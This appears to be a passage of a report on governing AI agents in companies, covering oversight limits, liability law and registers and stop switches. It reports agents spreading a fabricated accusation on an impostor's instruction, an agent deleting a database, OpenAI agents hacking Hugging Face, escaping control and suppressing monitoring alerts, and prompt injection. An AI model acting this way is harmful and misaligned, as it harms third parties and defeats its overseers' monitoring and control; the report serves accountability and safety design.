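The figures compare different people as well as different levels of experience. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before they became experienced. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have looked careful only because they hadn't changed the settings. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so new users probably gain experience quickly.

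Checking an agent less can be reasonable when it has a good record, but a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent has completed *n* independent, similar actions without an error, then by a common rule of thumb its highest plausible error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 correct payments, the true rate could still be 0.3%. The ten agents in the earlier example would reach 1,000 actions in less than three and a half hours, and at that error rate they could make almost one mistake an hour.

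The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any errors and that future work will resemble past work. A thousand correct payments to known suppliers are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a supplier's new bank details.

The argument also holds that success leads companies to give agents more access. After three months of perfect invoices, a finance director might well let the agent run payroll too. This is plausible, but Anthropic's figures cover approvals and interruptions, not credentials, so they don't show whether companies do this. If they do, the agent's good record on invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle payroll, which it has never run.

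### Who gains the speed and who bears the harm

A company decides how fast its agents work, but it may not pay for all of their mistakes. Suppose a faster setup saves a company £3,000 a month but creates a 1% chance each month of £400,000 in harm. The expected harm is £4,000 a month, so the company should reject the setup if it would bear the whole loss. If suppliers and customers would bear three-quarters of the loss, the company's expected share is only £1,000 a month. The company then has an expected gain of £2,000 a month from the faster setup, even though the company, its suppliers and its customers together have an expected loss of £1,000.

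*Agents of Chaos* shows how agents can harm outsiders. In a test after the study's main two weeks, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner, made up an accusation against a named person, and told Ash to spread it as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking about the message. A person accused this way would have had no say in how Ash was set up and no way to stop the agent. The people whose emails Ash disclosed had also never agreed to let an agent handle them.

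Nobody was making money from Ash, however. The RubyGems attack is a better real-world example, because OpenAI's agents used the service and RubyGems had to deal with the junk packages. But neither case shows that anyone took more risk because other people would bear the harm. This central claim of the incentive argument so far has more support from economic reasoning than from data about agents.

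The company that He and colleagues studied had a smaller version of this problem. Its target counted merged pull requests, so managers saw the gains. The extra work fell on reviewers, and the target didn't measure how much review each change received. The same developers often both write and review code, so the conflict was probably milder than one between a company and its suppliers.

Some deployers are careless even when they have a lot to lose. PocketOS depended on the database that its agent deleted, and William Baude lost his own teaching notes. Making deployers pay for harm would not have given either a much stronger reason to be careful. It might do more to deter a company that understands the risk and accepts it because others will bear the harm.

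### The case for more automation

The opposing view is that agents can be easier to govern than people. When a clerk pays an invoice, the accounting system records the payment, but anything else about it depends on her memory and honesty. An agent can leave a copy of everything it read, every request it made and every answer it received. *Agents of Chaos* is good evidence for this. Shapira and colleagues could trace, message by message, how a stranger's secret led the agent Ash to wipe its mail client, and their website links to the raw logs. If a human assistant had done this, the researchers would have had to rely on the assistant's account.

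Software can also enforce rules as fast as agents act. A policy layer that blocks payments above £5,000 can check all 300 actions an hour, so the reviewer's 10% limit doesn't apply to it. Software doesn't get tired either, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier's catch rate stayed flat while the testers' fell. If a company lowers the payment limit to £2,000, the new rule can apply to every agent within minutes, whereas some staff may still be using the old limit a month later.

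Human review was often cursory before companies used agents. Even at the start of the study by He and colleagues, 61% of pull requests received no written comment from a person. Critics of automated review should compare it with the review companies actually had, in which colleagues often approved changes without comment.

Scientific peer review offers some evidence of how good automated reviewers can be. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. They judged that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference, where 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones.

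Finally, better models may make fewer mistakes. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* already recognised many attacks, and newer models may recognise more. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors as a hurried clerk, a company that insists on using the clerk chooses the more harmful option.

### When each side is right

Complete logs help only if a company keeps them and can interpret them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that companies and universities were still working on tools to explain why an agent had misbehaved. A log that contained only Ash's reports would also have recorded the secret as gone.

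Software can enforce a rule at machine speed if it can check compliance, but it can't determine whether a request to reset a mail client is proportionate. People have to make such judgments, and because their attention is limited, they can give less of it to each decision as agents get faster.

Automated reviewers are most useful alongside people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to add less than a second person. In the conference survey, 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Reviewing a scientific paper is very different from approving a payment, but a company that used similar models to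 make and check payments could have the same weakness.

Better models reduce harm only if their error rate falls faster than their workload grows. If a company's agents take 3.1 times as many actions, their error rate must fall by more than two-thirds to reduce the number of errors. Some failures don't come from a lack of skill. When someone uses the owner's name in a new private channel, even an excellent model needs reliable information about who is typing. Shapira and colleagues think better engineering could fix many of the failures they saw, such as the missing tool for deleting email, but they regard prompt injection as built into the way these models work.

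Both sides could be right about the company with ten agents. Suppose written rules settle 280 of the 300 actions each hour and the other 20 need judgment. Software could check the 280, and a reviewer could spend two minutes on each of the 20 and still have 20 minutes left for random checks. This would probably be better oversight than most companies had when clerks did all the work.

But this depends on sorting the actions correctly. Unless someone had already written a rule to hold payment for the broken chairs, as the clerk did, the software would have counted that payment among the 280 and let it through.

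## Who answers for harm in law and contract

An agent's mistake can harm people who never agreed to its use. Suppose the chair supplier lets customers look up their orders in its database, and the invoice agent has a token for it. The coordinator starts a subagent to reconcile a month of orders, and the subagent loads a skill that the clerk's employer downloaded from a marketplace. The skill's description is "Remove duplicate orders". Its script treats any two orders for the same item on the same day as duplicates and deletes 1,200 records, most of them other customers' orders. The supplier spends £60,000 rebuilding the records and wants the money back.

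### Five parties behind one deletion

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and safeguards | That the model would sometimes choose the wrong skill |
| Framework developer | How skills load, and whether their scripts need approval | That some users would run downloaded scripts unread |
| Skill author | The description and the script | That customers sometimes place the same order twice on purpose |
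| Deployer (the clerk's employer) | The choice of skill, the token and the agent's limits | That a deletion script might delete the wrong records |
| Employee (the clerk) | The request, and perhaps one approval | Very little, if nobody told her which skills the subagents could load |

The supplier also contributed, because it issued a token that let one customer delete another's orders.

SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) compares agents with cloud computing, where the vendor secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. That division follows the layers of the technology, but an agent's authority runs across models, platforms, partners and customers, so the layers don't show who should pay for harm.

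Some executives hold the deployer primarily responsible for harm. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the invoicing company Basware argues that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, accepts that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but says a company can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. Both work for software vendors, which benefit if customers accept this view. The table still mostly supports their view, because the employer chose both the skill and the token.

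### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes how computing spreads responsibility. She took the term "the problem of many hands" from political theory. When many people contribute to a harm, there may be no one who both caused it and was clearly at fault. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software, missing safety hardware, poor testing and exaggerated claims of reliability all contributed. Each of the five parties to the deletion could similarly blame the other four.

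In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it will behave. A machine that learns in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

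His argument fits only part of this case. The subagent's choice of skill was hard to predict, but the script is ordinary code that deletes repeat orders every time it runs, and anyone who read it could have noticed this. The argument fits better when an agent writes its own skills, because its behaviour then changes after people have stopped checking it.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a nearby human can absorb blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators although an indicator light had misled them about an open valve.

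The clerk is in a similar position if she clicked "approve" on a prompt that showed only the script's name. Wilczek warns that reviewers who click through a long queue are left with the blame. The problem of many hands and a crumple zone can also occur together. If nobody can tell what each of five parties contributed, people are tempted to blame the one whose name is in the log.

### Liability without control

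The main objection to Matthias is that the law can hold someone liable without showing that they knew and controlled everything. An employer usually has to pay when its delivery driver carelessly causes a crash at work, even if the employer trained the driver well. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

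Even negligence, which does require carelessness, requires only that someone could foresee the general kind of harm. The clerk's employer could easily have predicted that a script for deleting records might delete the wrong ones, although nobody there predicted that this script would mistake repeat orders for duplicates.

This is a good reply on compensation but a weaker one on moral blame, because making someone pay doesn't make them guilty. Nissenbaum supported strict liability for some software but warned against treating compensation as a substitute for accountability. The employer's insurer could pay the supplier £60,000 without anyone explaining the deletion or removing the skill.

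Liability also does little for a victim who can't identify the defendant, as RubyGems couldn't for four months. And if liability is too broad, a programmer who shares a free skill might stop because one bug could cost her £60,000.

### What existing law already covers

According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), no US federal statute deals specifically with liability for AI agents, but general rules cover much of what they do.

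Agency law is the first of these, and it uses "agent" to mean a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who abandons the job for a private errand. It can't use that argument about its own software, because the law doesn't treat software as having purposes of its own.

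For the same reason, an employer that runs a whole delegation chain can't blame one of its subagents as it might blame an independent contractor.

Contracts work similarly. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. If the invoice agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40, the company is probably bound by the order, though it might escape if the seller must have realised the order was a mistake. The procurement agent that accepted harmful terms within its financial limit would probably have bound its company too.

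The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could book a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the website said the discount couldn't be claimed after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and owed Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

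Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. The ruling is well known but has limited authority, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. It also involved a chatbot that only gave advice to a customer of the company that ran it. When a skill damages a stranger's data, it is harder to say who owed the stranger a duty of care.

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, according to a discussion for congressional staff reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026). One speaker, Aaron Rieke, formerly worked at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. He argued that the law would focus on the company's conduct and not treat the model as the responsible party.

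AI companies' own warnings could help either side in such cases. Hawthorne (2026), in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have conceded that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm third parties. An injured company could quote this as evidence that the harm was foreseeable, while the defendant could quote it to argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. The injured company might reply that, if so, it was unreasonable to use the agent at all, or at least to give it that much access.

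Product liability for software depends on whether the software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot proceed, but did not find the company liable. A skill is harder to classify because much of it is prose. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms, because their complaint was about the book's ideas. A court might therefore treat a skill's faulty script as a product and its faulty instructions as advice. The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

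### Hacking laws and intent

Existing law fits agents least well when it requires a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Victims with at least $5,000 in losses can also sue under it. Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that this is a problem in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, because no person at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the CFAA as it stands.

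Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite at a Senate hearing. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment with a confession included.

But substituting an employee for the software adds the criminal intent that prosecutors lack. American courts can attribute an employee's intent to the employer if the employee was acting on the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. The law recognises no such intent in software. The rule that software is its user's instrument therefore helps an injured company in a contract or negligence claim, but a prosecutor must still find intent among people who may not have known what was happening.

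Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, thinks repeated incidents change this. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they might. His argument is persuasive about risk but less so about intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that one is breaking into a particular system. That general knowledge comes closer to recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

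Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred civil defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, including knowledge where the law requires it.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Three lawsuits against OpenAI test these rules. The Florida Attorney General sued in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, under the state's deceptive practices act and common law. The suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Dickinson Wright. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued on 29 September. The California Attorney General filed the third suit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, on 16 November.

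| Plaintiff | Legal basis | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Deceptive and unfair practices, common law | A ban on developing new models without guardrails that a third party has approved |
| LASST | California's unfair competition and computer crime laws | An order against unauthorised access to other people's systems |
| California | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, surrender of profits, civil penalties |

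OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The dispute is over whether OpenAI broke the law. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs of escape. Ignoring and missing those signs would have very different legal consequences, because ignoring a sign implies knowledge, while missing it may be only careless.

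Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the law LASST is using requires it to show an injury of its own. This is unusually difficult for LASST, which claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident, but doesn't claim that anyone hacked it. The obvious plaintiff, Hugging Face, had indicated it wouldn't sue and had agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The party with the best claim may have business reasons not to bring it, which is one argument for letting public authorities act.

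California's nuisance claim avoids that difficulty because it concerns danger to the community and doesn't depend on a particular victim. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but the requests for lost profits and changed practices probably matter more.

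OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, it told CBS News that California appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI isn't excused because other labs have the same problem, though a court might consider their practices when deciding what reasonable care requires.

OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published, but California uses some of the company's disclosures against it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company's disclosures can therefore become evidence that it knew about a problem, and other companies may disclose less unless the law requires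 them to report.

By mid-November no court had ruled on California's claims, and OpenAI was still contesting LASST's. The complaints' detailed accounts of what OpenAI knew are allegations.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, which would address the problem of intent directly. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop the operator or the developer.

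The phrase "had reason to know" would help prosecutors most, because a developer could no longer avoid liability by staying ignorant. But capable coding agents generally have some ability to hack, so most cases would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

The rule for operators is less clear in this summary, because an agent can't be reckless in the legal sense. Hawley has applied the rule to people's conduct, writing in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court that read the rule this way would ask how the employer chose the clerk's skills and credentials.

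The bill is not law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. The bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a separate bill that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes. The "AGENT" in Warner's title is an acronym that includes "Gatekeeper Exchange" and "Nondiscriminatory Transfer".

### Provider and deployer duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee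 it. A deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet, and an agent that pays invoices or reconciles orders would probably fall outside them. The AI Act also relies mainly on regulators and fines, so it wouldn't directly compensate the supplier.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity, so many skills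 would be excluded.

The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, but only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally. It might help a person whose home agent deletes family photographs, but not the chair supplier, which would have to rely on contract and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

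### What a contract can move

Vendors can use contracts to pass costs to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its Commercial Terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 that software companies claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them, and she identified this general pattern as one of the barriers to accountability.

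Depending on the rest of the contract, a phrase like "solely responsible" could mean that the customer gives up only its own claims against the vendor, or that it also promises to reimburse the vendor for claims by other people (an indemnity).

Suppose a court finds the clerk's employer and the framework vendor each liable to the supplier for the full £60,000 and would normally split the cost 70 to 30 between them.

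| Terms between employer and vendor | If the supplier collects from the employer | If it collects from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | Employer £42,000, vendor £18,000 | Employer £42,000, vendor £18,000 |
| Employer gives up claims against vendor | Employer £60,000 | Employer £42,000, vendor £18,000 |
| Employer also indemnifies vendor | Employer £60,000 | Employer £60,000 |

The supplier receives £60,000 in every case. It never signed the vendor's terms, so those terms can't take away its right to sue the vendor. They only determine who bears the cost once the supplier has been paid. Liability firebreaks also can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to them. The European directive goes further and forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract.

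A customer's indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay, so a vendor that has paid the supplier bears the loss if the customer goes bankrupt. Speakers on the panel that Keith covered discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, an American law on nuclear accidents.

Dickinson Wright sees the law moving towards holding vendors liable while contracts shift the cost to customers. Both can happen at once, because a new law could make vendors liable to third parties and an indemnity could then require customers to cover the cost. But courts are generally unwilling to enforce a promise to cover someone else's criminal punishment, and a prison sentence can't be transferred to a customer. If the Hawley–Murphy bill became law, its criminal penalties would therefore be the hardest for vendors to pass on.

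### Who pays for the deleted orders

The supplier's best claim is probably against the clerk's employer. The subagent was the employer's instrument, so the deletion counts as something the employer did. If the database's terms of use forbid customers from altering other people's orders, the employer has probably broken a contract, and the supplier may not need to prove carelessness.

Without such a contract, the supplier would have to rely on negligence, which is less certain. Installing a deletion script without reading it and giving it access to someone else's database looks careless. But many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and they differ on whether damaged data counts as damaged property. The employer could also argue for lower damages because the supplier's token allowed far too much access.

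The skill's author made the most obvious mistake, but may be the hardest party to collect from. She may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money. She could also argue that she never suggested running the script on another company's database. If she had written it to destroy data, she might face criminal charges, and the employer might still have to pay damages for installing the script without a review.

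Claims against the framework developer and the model provider would need evidence that each did something wrong. The supplier would have a reasonable case against the developer if the framework skipped a prompt that its documentation promised before any script ran, but a much weaker one if the framework worked as documented. The model provider would be even harder to hold responsible, since a skill called "Remove duplicate orders" was a plausible choice for reconciling orders.

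A hacking prosecution is unlikely because nobody intended the deletion and the supplier had issued the token, which makes it harder to call the access unauthorised.

The clerk would probably pay the supplier nothing, because the supplier would collect from her employer. But she could still be blamed inside the company. A judgment against the employer wouldn't establish who had approved the skill or requested such a powerful token. If the employer kept no record of either decision, the clerk's approval of the subagent's script might be the only human decision in the log.

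## Designing governance in before deployment

When a company sets up an agent, it can record who approved a skill and who asked for a powerful token in a few minutes. If it waits until a supplier has lost 1,200 records, it may never find out. The company can also insist on answers most easily before the agent has any access, because nobody depends on it yet, whereas suspending an agent that pays the invoices every morning would make payments late.

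### An owner and a written purpose

The first step is to name an owner, because someone has to make the later decisions. The invoice agent's owner is the head of accounts payable, with a deputy for when she is away. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to write risk ownership into their policies for agents. If a company names nobody, the vendor's default settings and whichever engineer installed the agent will determine most of the later decisions.

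The owner then writes down what the agent is for, specifically enough to show which tasks fall outside its purpose. If the purpose is "help with finance", nobody could object if the agent started running payroll. "Pay existing suppliers for goods that arrived in good condition" excludes payroll and much else. Writing the purpose may also show that the company doesn't need an agent. IMDA points out that software with fixed steps suits some jobs better. For example, an ordinary program can match invoice numbers to orders.

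The owner also lists forbidden actions, especially those that might look helpful, such as changing a supplier's bank details so that a payment goes through. Engineers need this list to know which actions to block. Each prohibition needs a software control and a test in which someone tries to get past it. IMDA describes such a test at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked the company's agents increasingly indirect questions about other parts of the business, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. For the invoice agent, a tester could email a false change of bank details and check whether the supplier's record changes.

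### Autonomy set by consequence

How much an agent may do without approval should depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. If nobody sets these limits before deployment, one approval setting tends to cover every action, and a reviewer either has to approve harmless lookups or never sees high-stakes payments.

Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company first scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It never works on the riskiest 10%, such as security changes.

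The method is sensible, but Dayos's example shows that reversibility is easy to misjudge. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent gave an impostor access to a colleague's account, resetting the password again wouldn't recover the files the impostor had copied. The person who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits only a sample every two weeks. Unless something else verifies who is asking, password resets probably belong in a stricter group.

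The agent also judges how urgent and complex each request is. It could mistake a security change for a routine request, so its credential should not allow security changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

A company can also make an action easier to reverse. If the invoice agent schedules payments at nine in the morning and the bank releases them at four, the clerk has seven hours to cancel a bad one. The company can then reasonably let the agent schedule payments that it wouldn't let the agent send instantly.

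### The register

A register lists every agent that a company runs. Without one, the company can't tell which agents use a faulty skill or who should answer a complaint about one of them. Here is a completed entry for the invoice agent:

| Entry | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | AP-07, with its own account in the accounting system |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable (deputy: finance operations manager) |
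| Purpose | Pay existing suppliers for goods that arrived in good condition |
| Forbidden | Editing supplier records, running payroll, deleting records, starting agents not listed here |
| May do alone | Read invoices, match orders, schedule payments up to £5,000 each and £40,000 a day |
| Needs approval | Any payment above £5,000, from the clerk on duty, who sees the supplier, the order and any hold |
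| Access | Read the accounts mailbox and orders; schedule payments with a token that expires at noon |
| Components | One fixed model version, matching skill 1.4, and matching and payment subagents with the same owner |
| Known weakness | Cannot tell whether goods arrived damaged, so warehouse staff enter holds in the accounting system |
| Who can stop it | Any finance clerk or the IT engineer on duty |
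| Who can restart it | The owner or her deputy |
| How to stop it | Block account AP-07, cancel its tokens, then check the payments due for release at 4 p.m. |
| Last drill | 3 November: payments continued for four minutes after the stop; engineer to fix by 17 November |
| Recovery | Ledger backup under a separate login, the bank's number for recalling payments, written steps for paying by hand |
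| Records | Audit trail that the agent cannot alter, kept by IT |
| Contact for outsiders | A staffed phone number on every payment notice |
| Review | After any change to the model, tools, skills, limits or default settings, and at least every six months |
| Expiry | 30 April, unless the owner renews it |

The line describing the known weakness is probably the most useful, because warehouse staff can learn from it that the agent depends on them. Adding an outside contact takes almost no effort, and one would have helped RubyGems in May.

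A spreadsheet like this soon goes out of date unless software relies on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running and denying access to any that aren't listed. IMDA wants one central system to issue every agent's identity, partly to prevent "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without anyone managing them. An agent that runs on a clerk's laptop and uses her login doesn't need its own identity, so a company would also have to look for agents elsewhere, for example in its bills from model providers.

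### Why the owner needs an off switch

Suppose a supplier phones late on a Friday to ask why the company has paid it twice, and the agent's next run starts on Saturday morning. The head of accounts payable has to judge whether this is a single duplicate or the first of many. If only an engineer can suspend the agent and he has gone home, she cannot stop Saturday's run whatever she decides, but she will still have to explain its payments on Monday. Her name in the register would then only make her a convenient person to blame, like the operators in Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

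The power to suspend the agent is also of little use to an owner who knows too little about it. If she doesn't know that the payment agent has its own token, she might stop the coordinator and leave the payment agent running. If she can't tell a fault from a busy morning, she might never suspend the agent, because every false alarm delays payments. She needs to know what the agent can reach, how it usually behaves, how it tends to fail and what stopping it will interrupt, but she doesn't need to understand how a language model works.

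She may also be reluctant to use the switch if the company judges her on how many invoices it pays on time, because leaving the agent running is safer for her. The company could agree in advance not to penalise anyone who suspends an agent in good faith.

IMDA's account of a report-drafting system at the consultancy PwC Singapore shows how a company can divide the work of governance. The "use case owner" is accountable for appropriate use and human oversight, a risk team advises on controls, and a technical unit builds and monitors the system. A company copying this arrangement would also need to specify who can switch the system off, which the account doesn't mention.

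More people should be able to stop an agent than restart it, because a needless stop slows the finance team down for a morning, while a careless restart could repeat the fault. The company also has to decide what happens when nobody is available. IMDA suggests refusing actions by default if the people who should approve them can't be reached.

### Rehearsing the stop and the recovery

A stop procedure that nobody has tried may not work. In the drill recorded in the register, the coordinator halted as soon as the clerk blocked the agent's account, but the payment agent continued for four minutes because the accounting system didn't check for cancelled tokens. It scheduled 12 more payments in that time, one every 20 seconds. The number of actions an agent takes after a stop order is roughly its speed multiplied by the delay, so faster agents need to be stopped more quickly.

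The finance team then has to find those 12 payments, cancel them before four o'clock and pay the remaining invoices by hand. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills when agents take over their work, so the team may no longer know how to pay invoices by hand. A drill should therefore include a morning in which the team works without the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can restore one that worked. Restoring it could undo a bad update but won't reverse a payment the agent has already made, so recovery plans have to cover the agent's effects as well as its software.

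### Review and retirement

An owner approves a particular combination of model, tools, skills and limits, and the approval becomes less relevant each time one of them changes. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases, a company checks a procurement agent's broad permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments without setting off an alert.

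IMDA recommends defining in advance what triggers a review, including new models and tools, changes in the business, worse performance and new regulations. It would review prompt refinements more lightly than new models. That is reasonable for most edits, but reviewers should judge a change by what the agent could do afterwards rather than by how much text changed.

Some changes happen without anyone at the company making them. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, users who had never chosen a mode got a different form of oversight. Documents can also go out of date. Cyber Sierra, which makes an agent that completes security questionnaires, found that the agent gave inaccurate answers when it drew on outdated documents, and keeping the same model version wouldn't have prevented this.

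Retiring an agent is the easiest step to skip, because an unused agent causes no trouble until someone misuses its access or a forgotten schedule starts it again. The owner has to cancel its credentials and schedules, find any people or agents that still depend on it, and arrange for someone to keep its records. If the agent has an expiry date, she has to decide whether to keep it, but payments it handles could also stop because she missed an email. Warning both her and her deputy a month ahead would make that less likely.

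### Three ways to organise control

A company can have a central committee approve every agent. The committee sees all the proposals, so it may notice that two agents together could do something neither should do. The main drawback is delay. If the committee can review five agents a week and teams propose eight, 60 will be waiting after 20 weeks, and the next team will face a 12-week wait. Some teams will probably give up and run an agent under an employee's login, where the committee can't see it.

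A central team can reduce the delay by approving access in stages. According to IMDA, GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without MCP connections. Meanwhile, it worked on controls for wider use, and it later simplified a setup that developers had found cumbersome.

Business teams could instead approve their own agents. The head of accounts payable, unlike a central committee, knows which suppliers send duplicate invoices. But the rules may then be inconsistent. One team may require approval above £500 and another above £50,000 only because different people wrote the entries. The refund skill caused a loss because two teams in the same company had different rules.

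With automatic enforcement, software applies written rules to every action and people handle the exceptions. This is fast and consistent, but it makes the company dependent on whoever writes the rules. Suppose an engineer translates "existing suppliers" as "any supplier in the database", which includes 400 firms the company stopped using years ago. Every agent will apply that mistake, and the software won't flag payments to those firms for a person to review. The rules therefore need an owner and a reviewer too.

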